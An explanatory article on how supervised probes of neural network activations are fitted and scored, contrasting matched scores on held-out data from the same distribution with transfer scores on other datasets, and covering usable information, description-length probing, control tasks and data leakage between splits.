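# What a supervised probe measures when it is calibrated and tested on the same or on different data splits

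## What does it mean to calibrate a probe on one set of data and measure it on another?

A supervised probe is a small statistical model that predicts a chosen property of an input from the internal state of a neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what information is available at some point inside the network, such as the part of speech of a word, the position of an object in front of a robot, or whether a sentence is true. They fit the probe on examples with known answers, then score its predictions on further examples. These may come from the same dataset as the first examples or from a different one, and the two scores measure different things even when the network, the probe and the property are the same.

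### The network, its activations and the probe

A neural network computes its output through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. A language model has one list for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so researchers have to specify which layer and token position the probe reads. The list at that position is the representation. The network is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the probe learns.

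*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalizes this. A model f maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) is the representation of x at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, and a probing dataset supplies the pairs of x and z. The score depends on g, f, the data used to train f, and the probing dataset. People tend to report the result as a fact about f alone, which makes the probing dataset easy to forget.

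Truth is a convenient concrete case. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, assembled simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", each with a label of true or false, and ran them through LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. They kept the activations at layer 15 above the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, a vector h of 5,120 numbers. A linear probe in the form of logistic regression turns that vector into a probability:

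p(true | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The probe multiplies each activation in h by its weight in w, adds up the products and an offset b, and uses σ to map the total to a probability p between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means finding w and b that minimise the average loss, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. With more than two classes, a matrix W replaces w and a softmax function replaces σ. For a numerical label, such as a position in centimetres, the probe is a linear regression and the prediction is w · h + b.

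Marks and Tegmark also built a probe of the same linear form without optimisation. They subtracted the average representation of the false statements from the average representation of the true ones and used the difference as w.

### Calibrating an instrument

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points inside a network. A thermometer maker marks the liquid's level in melting ice and in boiling water, then divides the distance between the two marks. The user reads temperatures off this fixed scale. Similarly, calibrating a probe means fitting w and b on labelled examples, and measuring with it means scoring the fitted probe, unchanged, on examples that were not used for fitting. A thermometer calibrated on a mountain top, where water boils at a lower temperature, will misread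 at sea level, although its liquid still rises and falls with the temperature.

Calibration covers every choice that depends on labels, including the choice of layer. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, fits its probes on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark, uses another 256 to select the settings and the layer, and then applies the probes to other benchmarks. A researcher who picked the layer that works best on one of those other benchmarks would have calibrated partly on it.

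The word has a second meaning in statistics. A forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements given a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) treats this as a separate step after the probe is complete. The study takes examples that the probe has not seen, fits a correction curve to the probe's scores on half of them, and uses the other half to check how far the corrected probabilities are from the observed frequencies. A correction curve that always rises does not change the order of the examples, so a probe can rank statements perfectly and still give them the wrong probabilities. Conversely, a probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement in a balanced dataset is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish true statements from false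 ones. "Calibrate a probe" means fitting the probe, which does not guarantee that its probabilities are well calibrated. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, uses "calibration" in the same way, for fitting a small model that stands in for a large one.

### Accuracy, AUROC and R-squared

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe puts in the right class, and it depends on a threshold, usually p = 0.5. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and it needs no threshold. R-squared, which is used for numerical labels, is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean.

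AUROC and accuracy can differ sharply when the data change. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.3 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.1 and 0.2. Its AUROC is a perfect 1 because both true statements score higher than both false ones, but its accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 is only 50 per cent because it classifies all four as false. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means that the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses this property. Its prompts name either Alice, a character whose labels are correct, or Bob, whose labels are often wrong, and it scores probes only on examples where the two disagree. An AUROC of 1 then means that the probe's ranking fully matches Alice's labels, and an AUROC of 0 means that it fully matches Bob's.

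R-squared has no lower limit. If the labels average zero and a probe always predicts ten times the right value, the correlation is perfect but R-squared is −80. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports a similar result for probes on an image encoder that were moved between two sets of pictures in different visual styles. R-squared was −58.8, though the predictions still correlated with the correct values at 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other. The scale of the activations differed between the styles, and rescaling the probe's output using half of the new pictures raised R-squared to 0.16 and 0.31. These two figures describe a probe that has been adjusted to the new data, but the −58.8 alone makes the readout look worse than it is.

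### What "the same split" can mean

Two people who say that they calibrated and tested a probe on the same data may have done quite different things.

A probe's score on the examples used to fit it is not very informative, because a linear probe with thousands of weights can memorise their labels. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets contains 1,980 statements comparing two numbers. Each statement has 5,120 activations, so if the 1,980 activation vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any assignment of true and false to the statements, even a random one.

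The usual practice is to test a probe on examples held back when fitting it. Marks and Tegmark fit each probe on a random 80 per cent of a dataset and, when they test on the same dataset, use the remaining 20 per cent. The test examples are new to the probe but come from the same distribution as the examples it was fitted on.

Splitting examples at random may not make the test data independent if some examples are related. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, probed Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as request latency. Their data consist of long series, and they cut up to four windows from each. They split the data by series, using 500 series for fitting, 421 for selecting the settings and 422 for testing. If they had shuffled the windows instead, windows from one series could have ended up in both the fitting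 and test sets, and the probe might have scored well by recognising the series (a form of leakage between examples).

A matched score is a probe's score on new material from the distribution it was calibrated on. Only held-out examples and held-out groups give one, and the groups must be held out at random, because holding out a particular kind of group changes the distribution. Itkin's opinion forecasts involve no probe, but they illustrate the difference. One of his tests draws questions at random from the same pool as the calibration questions, which corresponds to a matched score with separate groups. Another combines new questions with communication networks of a type absent from calibration, which he notes alters several properties of the data at once. This corresponds to a test on a different distribution.

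### Four scores

The source is the distribution on which someone calibrates a probe, and the target is a different distribution on which they measure it. Four combinations are worth distinguishing.

| Score | Calibrate on | Measure on | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Source | New source examples | How well can a probe of this kind recover the label on this kind of data? |
| Transfer | Source | Target, with the probe unchanged | Does the readout fitted on the source carry over? |
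| Refitted target | Target | New target examples | How well can a fresh probe recover the label on the target? |
| Pooled | Source and target together | New examples from both | Can one readout serve both? |

Studies with many datasets often print the first three scores as a grid, with a row for each calibration set and a column for each test set. In the *U-Space* grid, the diagonal holds the matched scores, and every other cell is a transfer score. The refitted target score for a transfer cell is the diagonal entry in the same column. A pooled score requires a separate probe, fitted to the combined data. Marks and Tegmark fitted one to statements about cities and their negations, so that the probe could not rely on a feature that correlates with truth in the plain statements but with falsehood in the negated ones. They then tested it mostly on datasets outside the pool, and those results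 are transfer scores from a broader source. The pooled score itself is measured on held-out statements of the two kinds in the pool.

Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, trained Pi0, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on one household task after another. They fitted linear probes for the position of the gripper and of the object it handles, using the original scenes as the source and scenes with altered lighting, camera angle or layout as the target. They also refitted probes on the altered scenes. The transfer score was lower than both the source score and the refitted score in 96.6 per cent of the combinations of task and training stage for the gripper, and in 92.9 per cent for the object. Refitting recovered part of the loss, whereas the low transfer score alone would have suggested that the information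 was missing.

A probe refitted on the target data can score lower there than a probe calibrated on other data. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports this for six of seven language models. The probes measure a signal of the quality of the model's output, and the score is a partial correlation, where zero means no relation. For Qwen 2.5 3B, a probe calibrated on Wikipedia text scored 0.263 there and 0.190 on general web text, while a probe calibrated on the web text scored −0.021 on it. The paper attributes this to the fitting on web text, which mostly failed to settle on a stable direction. Because a refitted probe's score depends on how well the refitting went, a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent.

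### From layer-by-layer probing to tests across datasets

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors then used to represent words. Work on machine translation and sentence embeddings soon followed. At about the same time, Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for vision and introduced the name "probes". They attached probes to successive layers of a network trained to recognise images. In ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, the probes' error on validation images fell from 94 per cent after the first block to 31 per cent after the last. Probing studies came to typically report layer-by-layer curves like this, all built from matched scores.

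The method spread fastest in language research. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, ran seventeen probing tasks on several language models. Two years later, Belinkov wrote that hardly anyone had yet studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect the result.

Some early truth probes failed on ordinary statements, such as those containing the word "not", which made that gap harder to ignore. Marks and Tegmark made testing on other datasets central to their study, and *Quirky Language Models* calibrated probes in one character's context and tested them in the other's. A forum report, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, then compared probing methods on datasets collected from several papers. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) draws a finer distinction, between a new dataset for the same task, such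 as a different set of quiz questions, and a new task. It concludes that a strong score on the source data is not enough to show that a probe will be useful in deployment. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) treat the claim that a network represents something linearly as well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and evaluation dataset.

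"Knowledge" is a convenient label for what a matched score measures, and "transferability" for what a transfer score measures, though the pair does not appear to be settled terminology. Both words occur in the title of Liu and colleagues' paper, but there "transferability" means how useful a network's layers are for other tasks, with new classifiers fitted each time. *LUMOS* (2026) calls a probe's score on held-out answers a measure of "knowledge retention", and *U-Space* uses the word "transferability" in the heading for its cross-benchmark tests. Mavani and colleagues come closest to making this distinction. They count a label as known to the extent that a linear probe predicts it on held-out series, and they treat whether the fitted probe works unchanged on outside data as a separate question. They add that "know" here implies nothing about semantic understanding.

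## What is measured when the calibration and measurement data match?

When the calibration and measurement data match, a probe's score estimates how much information about a label that kind of probe can extract from a representation, on that kind of data. People often describe the score as how much information the representation contains, but that is a different quantity and is nearly useless for comparing networks or layers.

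### From loss to bits

The log loss that calibration minimises is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and giving it 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. (Most software uses natural logarithms, so divide its losses by 0.693.)

The average held-out loss means little until one compares it with the loss of a forecaster who never sees the activations. The best such forecaster gives each label its true frequency every time, and the resulting average loss is the entropy of the label:

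H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A label that is true half of the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe's held-out loss is 0.35 bits, using the activations has lowered the loss by 0.65 bits per example. For a label that is true 90 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the same loss would be a reduction of only 0.12 bits.

### Why mutual information is the wrong target

One candidate for what the 0.65 bits estimate is the mutual information between the label Y and the representation R:

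I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y | R) is the average loss of an ideal predictor who knows the true probability of every label given every possible representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed mutual information as the natural goal of probing. A real probe, they showed, has an expected loss of

H(Y | R) + KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. An expected loss of 0.35 bits therefore means that the mutual information is at least 0.65 bits. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complicated it is.

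The trouble is that almost any network would have the same mutual information, as Pimentel and colleagues went on to prove. The proof rests on the data-processing inequality, which holds for any function f:

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Anyone who has X can compute f(X), so having f(X) instead cannot improve their predictions of Y. A frozen network's activations are a function of its input, so they cannot hold more information about a label than the input does. They hold just as much if no two sentences produce identical activations, because the sentence could then in principle be recovered from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since two vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to be identical. The argument does not depend on training, so it also covers networks with random weights.

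*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case. A representation that assigned each sentence its own serial number would have the same mutual information with any label as the activations of the language model BERT, even though numbering sentences does nothing to work out their grammar.

Real probes are also far from the ideal predictor. Pimentel and colleagues trained multilayer neural networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from either multilingual BERT vectors or fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word regardless of context. In English, where the label had an entropy of 3.61 bits, the held-out loss was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, it was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The true mutual information with the label cannot be higher for fastText than for BERT, because BERT's vector determines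 the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The Turkish result, and smaller reversals in five other languages, must therefore come from imperfect probes and limited data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that people would learn about language from perfect probes but nothing about the representations, and that researchers should instead study how easily a probe can extract the information.

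### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already published a definition that takes the difficulty of extraction into account. It starts from a predictive family V, the set of predictors that somebody is willing or able to use, such as all logistic regressions on the activations. The lowest expected loss within the family is

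H_V(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](Y)]

Here f[R](Y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct label after reading R, and "inf" is the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the corresponding loss for predictors that ignore R. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a narrower family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. Similarly, a layer of a network can have more usable information about a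 label than the network's input has.

If the labels are numerical and V consists of linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, the usable information is proportional to R-squared times the variance of the label. Probing studies already use R-squared as a score.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that each part of the probing procedure corresponds to a part of this definition. Choosing the type of probe fixes V. Calibration searches V for the predictor with the lowest loss, and the average loss on held-out examples approximates that predictor's expected loss. Subtracting this average from the label's entropy gives an estimate of the usable information. The definition uses a single distribution both to choose f and to average its loss, so the calibration and measurement examples have to come from the same distribution.

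The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Calibration on a finite sample rarely finds the best member of the family, and no member has an expected loss below H_V(Y | R). So in expectation, the 0.65 bits are a lower bound on what logistic regression could extract from these activations. The estimate from a particular test set can still be too high by chance. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the true usable information and an estimate from N examples. For typical families, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples. More flexible families have looser bounds.

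### The exclusive-or case

Suppose a representation consists of two independent activations, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The label has an entropy of 1 bit and the two activations determine it, so the mutual information between the representation and the label is 1 bit.

Logistic regression extracts none of this information. The probe computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c and outputs σ(z), so z should be low for the inputs with label 0, (0,0) and (1,1), and high for those with label 1, (0,1) and (1,0). But the average z is (w₁ + w₂)/2 + c for both pairs, whatever the weights. Moving z in the wrong direction also raises the log loss more than an equal move in the right direction lowers it, so the loss is lowest when w₁, w₂ and c are all zero and the probe outputs 0.5 for every input. The loss is then 1 bit, and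 the usable information is 0.

A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can extract the whole bit. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the other computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The first unit's output minus twice the second's is 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 for the other two inputs. Subtracting 0.5, multiplying by a large enough number and applying σ brings the loss as close to zero as one likes.

Accuracy gives a different result for the linear family. The probe below, with z = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, classifies three of the four cases correctly.

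| x₁, x₂ | Label | Probability of 1 | Correct at 0.5? | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.27 | Yes | 0.45 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.73 | Yes | 0.45 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.73 | Yes | 0.45 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.95 | No | 4.40 |

Its accuracy is 75 per cent, well above chance, but its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than predicting 0.5 every time. The estimate of usable information from this probe would be −0.44 bits, although the true quantity is never negative for a family of probes that can ignore the representation. AUROC is 0.5 for this probe and for every other linear score. Switching x₁ on changes a linear score by the same amount whatever x₂ is, but it changes the label from 0 to 1 for one value of x₂ and from 1 to 0 for the other, so for every pair the score ranks correctly, it ranks another incorrectly. The label would therefore seem partly available to a linear probe in a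 paper that reported only accuracy, and not available at all in one that reported bits or AUROC.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information. If a later layer computed the exclusive-or and stored it as a single activation, logistic regression could extract the full bit from that layer, although the mutual information would be 1 bit at both layers.

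How much a probe can extract depends as much on the data distribution as on the probe family. If (1,1) never occurs and the other three inputs are equally common, the label equals x₁ + x₂, and logistic regression can extract all 0.92 bits of its entropy from the same two activations.

### What a representation adds to a baseline

Researchers often want to know what a representation offers beyond something simpler, such as the identity of the word. They usually fit one probe to the representation and another to the baseline, then subtract the baseline's score from the representation's. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* shows how this can mislead, using the example of a representation that marks a word's part of speech only when the word is not in its most common role. In the paper's example sentence, a probe on word identity gets 75 per cent of the words right and a probe on this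 representation gets 25 per cent. The difference is −50 points, even though the representation supplies exactly the information the baseline lacks.

Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, gives the probe both. One probe reads the baseline B joined to the representation R, and the other reads B with zeros in the place of R. The difference in the example is now +25 points. With log loss as the score, the method estimates

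I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

The correction changes some published conclusions. ELMo, an early language model, has two contextual layers on top of a layer of fixed word embeddings. Earlier studies had found more grammatical information in the first contextual layer than in the second. When Hewitt and colleagues subtracted the embedding baseline, they measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was therefore a decline in information that the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer model, part-of-speech information that the embeddings lacked also remained available much deeper into the network than ordinary subtraction had suggested.

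### The cost of extraction

Usable information depends on the best predictor in the family, however many examples it takes to find. Two representations can therefore have the same usable information even if a probe needs a hundred examples to learn to predict the labels from one and a million from the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) adds this effort to the score. In its setup, Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe too, so the message length must also account for the probe in some way.

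In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a model, then both of them fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σ (loss on each later block, from the probe fitted to all earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of classes. Take 1,000 balanced binary labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block costs 100 bits. If the probe loses 0.6 bits per label on the second block and 0.4 on the third, the total is 100 + 240 + 200 = 540 bits. With a representation that is harder to learn from, it might lose 0.9 on the second block and the same 0.4 on the third, for a total of 660. The final loss is the same in both cases, but the codelength separates them.

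The variational code length directly includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution over the weights, and the length of the message is the expected loss plus the divergence between that prior and Alice's final distribution. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send.

Voita and Titov tested both the variational and online codes on part-of-speech tags with ELMo. Accuracy rose only from 93.7 per cent at the embedding layer to 97.5 at the first contextual layer, while the online codelength fell from 173 to 96 kilobits. The ranking of the two contextual layers by accuracy changed with the random seed, but their codelengths remained clearly different. When each word type had a randomly assigned tag instead, accuracy at the embedding layer rose to 96.3 per cent, but the codelength also rose, to 302 kilobits. The two codes gave similar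 results here, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the variational code was often much looser and the online code tracked generalisation better.

A codelength grows with the dataset, so it is hard to compare across datasets. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, therefore prefer to plot the information that a probe can extract after N examples as a function of N. Under suitable conditions, the curve approaches the usable information as N grows, or the mutual information if the probe family includes the true relationship. The curve can start below zero, which means that the probe does worse than a predictor that ignores the representation. With few labelled examples of English grammatical relations, this happened to probes on BERT and two of its relatives because they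 overfitted the long vectors, while probes on fastText already did better than that predictor. The ranking of the representations therefore depended on the amount of data, so a claim such as "BERT encodes more grammar than fastText" needs to specify N.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) uses Bayesian model selection to address how hard it is to extract labels from a representation. It scores each pair of representation and probe by its evidence, which is the probability the pair assigns to all the labels together, averaged over a prior on the probe's possible outputs. The evidence is low if the probe is too simple to fit the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other labellings. The method then chooses the probe specification that maximises the evidence for each representation. Evidence is closely related to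 description length, because the probability of all the labels is the product of the probabilities of each label given the earlier ones, and the negative logarithm of that product is the length of an online code that updates after every label.

### Simple or expressive probes?

These methods partly respond to a disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. Early studies favoured linear probes because a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. Pimentel and colleagues reject this as a false dichotomy. They argue that a probe can only predict a label from information in the representation, so a better probe gives a better estimate of how much information is there, and a weak probe may miss some of it. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language.

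Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the older worry by rearranging the same formula. A probe's expected loss is

H(Y) − I(Y; R) + KL

so it can be low either because the representation is informative or because the probe fits the true probabilities well. Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem makes this point stronger than Zhu and Rudzicz do. If the activations at every layer determine the input, I(Y; R) is the same at every layer, and any difference in expected loss between layers comes from the KL term. An ideal probe would bring that term to zero everywhere and give every layer the same score. The difference that researchers hope to find between layers exists only because probes have limits, so the case for the most powerful probe possible is sound for estimating mutual information and unhelpful for finding out what a network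 has computed.

This does not establish that probes should be linear. Immer and colleagues found that for tasks about single words or pairs of words, the probe with the highest evidence was usually nonlinear, except on random representations. They also found that linear probes overfit without enough regularisation, so a linear probe is not necessarily simple. Pimentel and Cotterell call the restriction to linear probes arbitrary, and limit the data instead. Hewitt and colleagues treat the probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores a property. On this view, a high score from a linear probe is interesting because the hypothesis is so restrictive, while a low score is evidence against a linear encoding but does not rule out other encodings.

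### The labels tell the probe what to look for

Hewitt imagines a box that solves hard logic puzzles but writes its answers in two nonsense words, "blep" and "fren", one for each truth value. A coin toss during construction decided which word means true. A scientist with a few solved puzzles can work out the code, and the resulting decoder is a probe. The box does nearly all of the computation, but nothing in its output marks the words as truth values, so the scientist has to supply that interpretation with the labelled examples. A supervised probe's labels also supply an interpretation. Calibration finds the best readout of whatever property the researcher has chosen, whether or not the network represents it as a distinct category.

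The choice of labels can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues recount how Nanda and others fitted linear probes to the activations of OthelloGPT, a model trained on records of Othello games, to predict the state of the board. The probes were 62 to 75 per cent accurate when the labels were "black" and "white", but reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two labellings, because a piece is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or yours and White is to move. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn (up to swapping the names of the colours), which a linear probe cannot compute from those two features. Somebody who had tried only the colour labels could have concluded that the model had no linear representation of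 the board.

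## How much of a matched score comes from the model?

A high matched score can come from the probe, the way researchers split their examples, or the input itself, as well as from anything the network has computed. Each of these has its own check, and no check can replace another.

### Probes that learn the task

Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure what a probe can learn on its own by training it on a meaningless task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task keeps the inputs and possible labels but changes which label goes with which input. For parts of speech, they draw one of 45 tags at random for each distinct word and give every occurrence of the word that tag, so "dog" might be an adverb throughout the corpus. The network can't have learned this assignment in training, so the probe has to recognise each word from the network's activations and memorise its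 tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A probe can do well on held-out examples of the control task only because words recur. The best possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the fitting data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on held-out text.

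On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a linear probe predicted 97.2 per cent of the real tags and 71.2 per cent of the random ones correctly, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it was much better at memorising random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not raise selectivity.

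Hewitt and Liang also tested dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. In their control task, each distinct word was arbitrarily assigned to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0 per cent on this task and 92.3 on real grammar. A bilinear probe, the simplest they tried, was more selective but found only 89.0 per cent of the real edges. Even after tuning for selectivity, the nonlinear probes were usually more accurate than the bilinear one, or nearly as accurate, and the best of them reached 92.8 per cent against its 91.0. A researcher who uses only the most selective probe may therefore miss information that a network stores nonlinearly.

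Selectivity is hard to interpret. Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solver of a control task is a pure memoriser, which guesses the most common tag for words it has not seen. A control task gives a word the same tag everywhere, whereas in real English a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem. Its method, which obtains labels by prompting the language model instead of adding a separate classifier, got 74.48 per cent of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that random labels cannot be in the representation. Each random label is determined by the word, and activations usually make the word easy to identify, so control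 accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. A linear probe on ELMo's second contextual layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The second layer's probe was more selective only because its accuracy on the control task was lower (65.2 against 71.2 per cent). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to extract from that layer. That is a good reason to distrust the small accuracy gap, but it does not show that the second layer has more grammatical information. Conditional probing, which gives the probe the word embeddings in both cases, still put the first layer slightly ahead.

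Researchers still use control tasks and can adapt them to whatever shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that only position can help predict them. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

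Voita and Titov argue that probes don't need to be tuned for selectivity if they are evaluated by codelength. In their experiment, codelength distinguished real tags from random ones even with a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity.

### Untrained networks

Another check is to fit the same probe to an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang did this with a version of ELMo that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in the layer that mixes in context.

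| Representation | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | Nonlinear accuracy | Nonlinear selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random contextual layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Training the contextual layers added less than one point of part-of-speech accuracy, so most of that score does not come from training them. The gain was clearly larger on dependency edges, where a bilinear probe got 79.9 per cent right with the random layer, 89.7 with the first trained layer and 84.5 with the second.

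A random layer does well because it scrambles its input but leaves the word, and some of its neighbours, recoverable. With plenty of labelled examples, a probe can then make up for what the network lacks. Hewitt and Liang recount that Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that untrained networks nearly matched trained ones on part-of-speech tags, but that the trained networks did clearly better when the probe had fewer labelled examples.

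The linear probe in the table had a selectivity of 20.6 even on the random layer, which had learned nothing. The trained embeddings underneath probably supplied the information. Words with similar roles tend to have similar embeddings, and a probe can exploit this for real tags but not for random ones. This result is a reason for caution about the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which takes high selectivity to mean that a probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the property.

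The share of a probe's score that is present before training varies with the task. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, fitted linear probes throughout the training of several vision networks to predict how badly the finished network would do on each example. The squared correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.01 before training to 0.19 afterwards for a network that classifies images, and from 0.06 to 0.20 for one that fills in missing patches of images. Nearly a third of the second network's final figure was therefore present before training, presumably because some patches are harder to fill in than others for reasons that are visible in the surrounding pixels.

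### Examples that are not really separate

A linear probe with 5,120 weights can generally fit any labelling of Marks and Tegmark's 1,500 or so city statements, or of their number comparisons, so its score is informative only on examples that weren't used to fit it. Even with a random split, the training and test sets can depend on each other, which can raise or lower the score.

Marks and Tegmark also have a second set, with the word "not" inserted in each statement. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false, and "The city of Denver is not in Vietnam" is true. Suppose someone combines the two sets, fits a probe on a random 80 per cent of each and tests it on the rest. Four times out of five, the negation of a test statement will be among the fitting examples, with the opposite label. A probe that has memorised the pairing of Denver and Vietnam as "true" will then get the test statement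 wrong. Probes fitted on this kind of split have scored well below 50 per cent, whereas on independent examples a probe that finds no signal should predict the more common label and score about 50 per cent or more.

This can happen without negations. If a dataset has five true and five false statements about India, and the fitting set receives all five true ones and three of the false ones, both statements left for testing are false. Anything the probe learns about India from the imbalance in the fitting set pushes it towards calling them true. Balancing the labels within each group makes the test labels depend on the fitting labels, even though it looks like careful design. When the examples in a group all share a label, the leak raises the score instead, because the probe can get the answer right just by recognising the group.

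The remedy, as with Mavani and colleagues' series, is to split by group, so that all the statements about Denver are on the same side of the split. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) do this for multiple-choice questions in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. They run a language model once for each answer option and fit a probe to predict the gap between the option's ideal probability (1 if it is correct, 0 otherwise) and the model's own. The gaps for one question sum to zero, so the last of the four can be calculated from the other three. Miao and colleagues therefore keep all the options of a question on the same side. They also avoid 90,000 auxiliary training questions because many appear in other benchmarks, including ones they might have used to test transfer.

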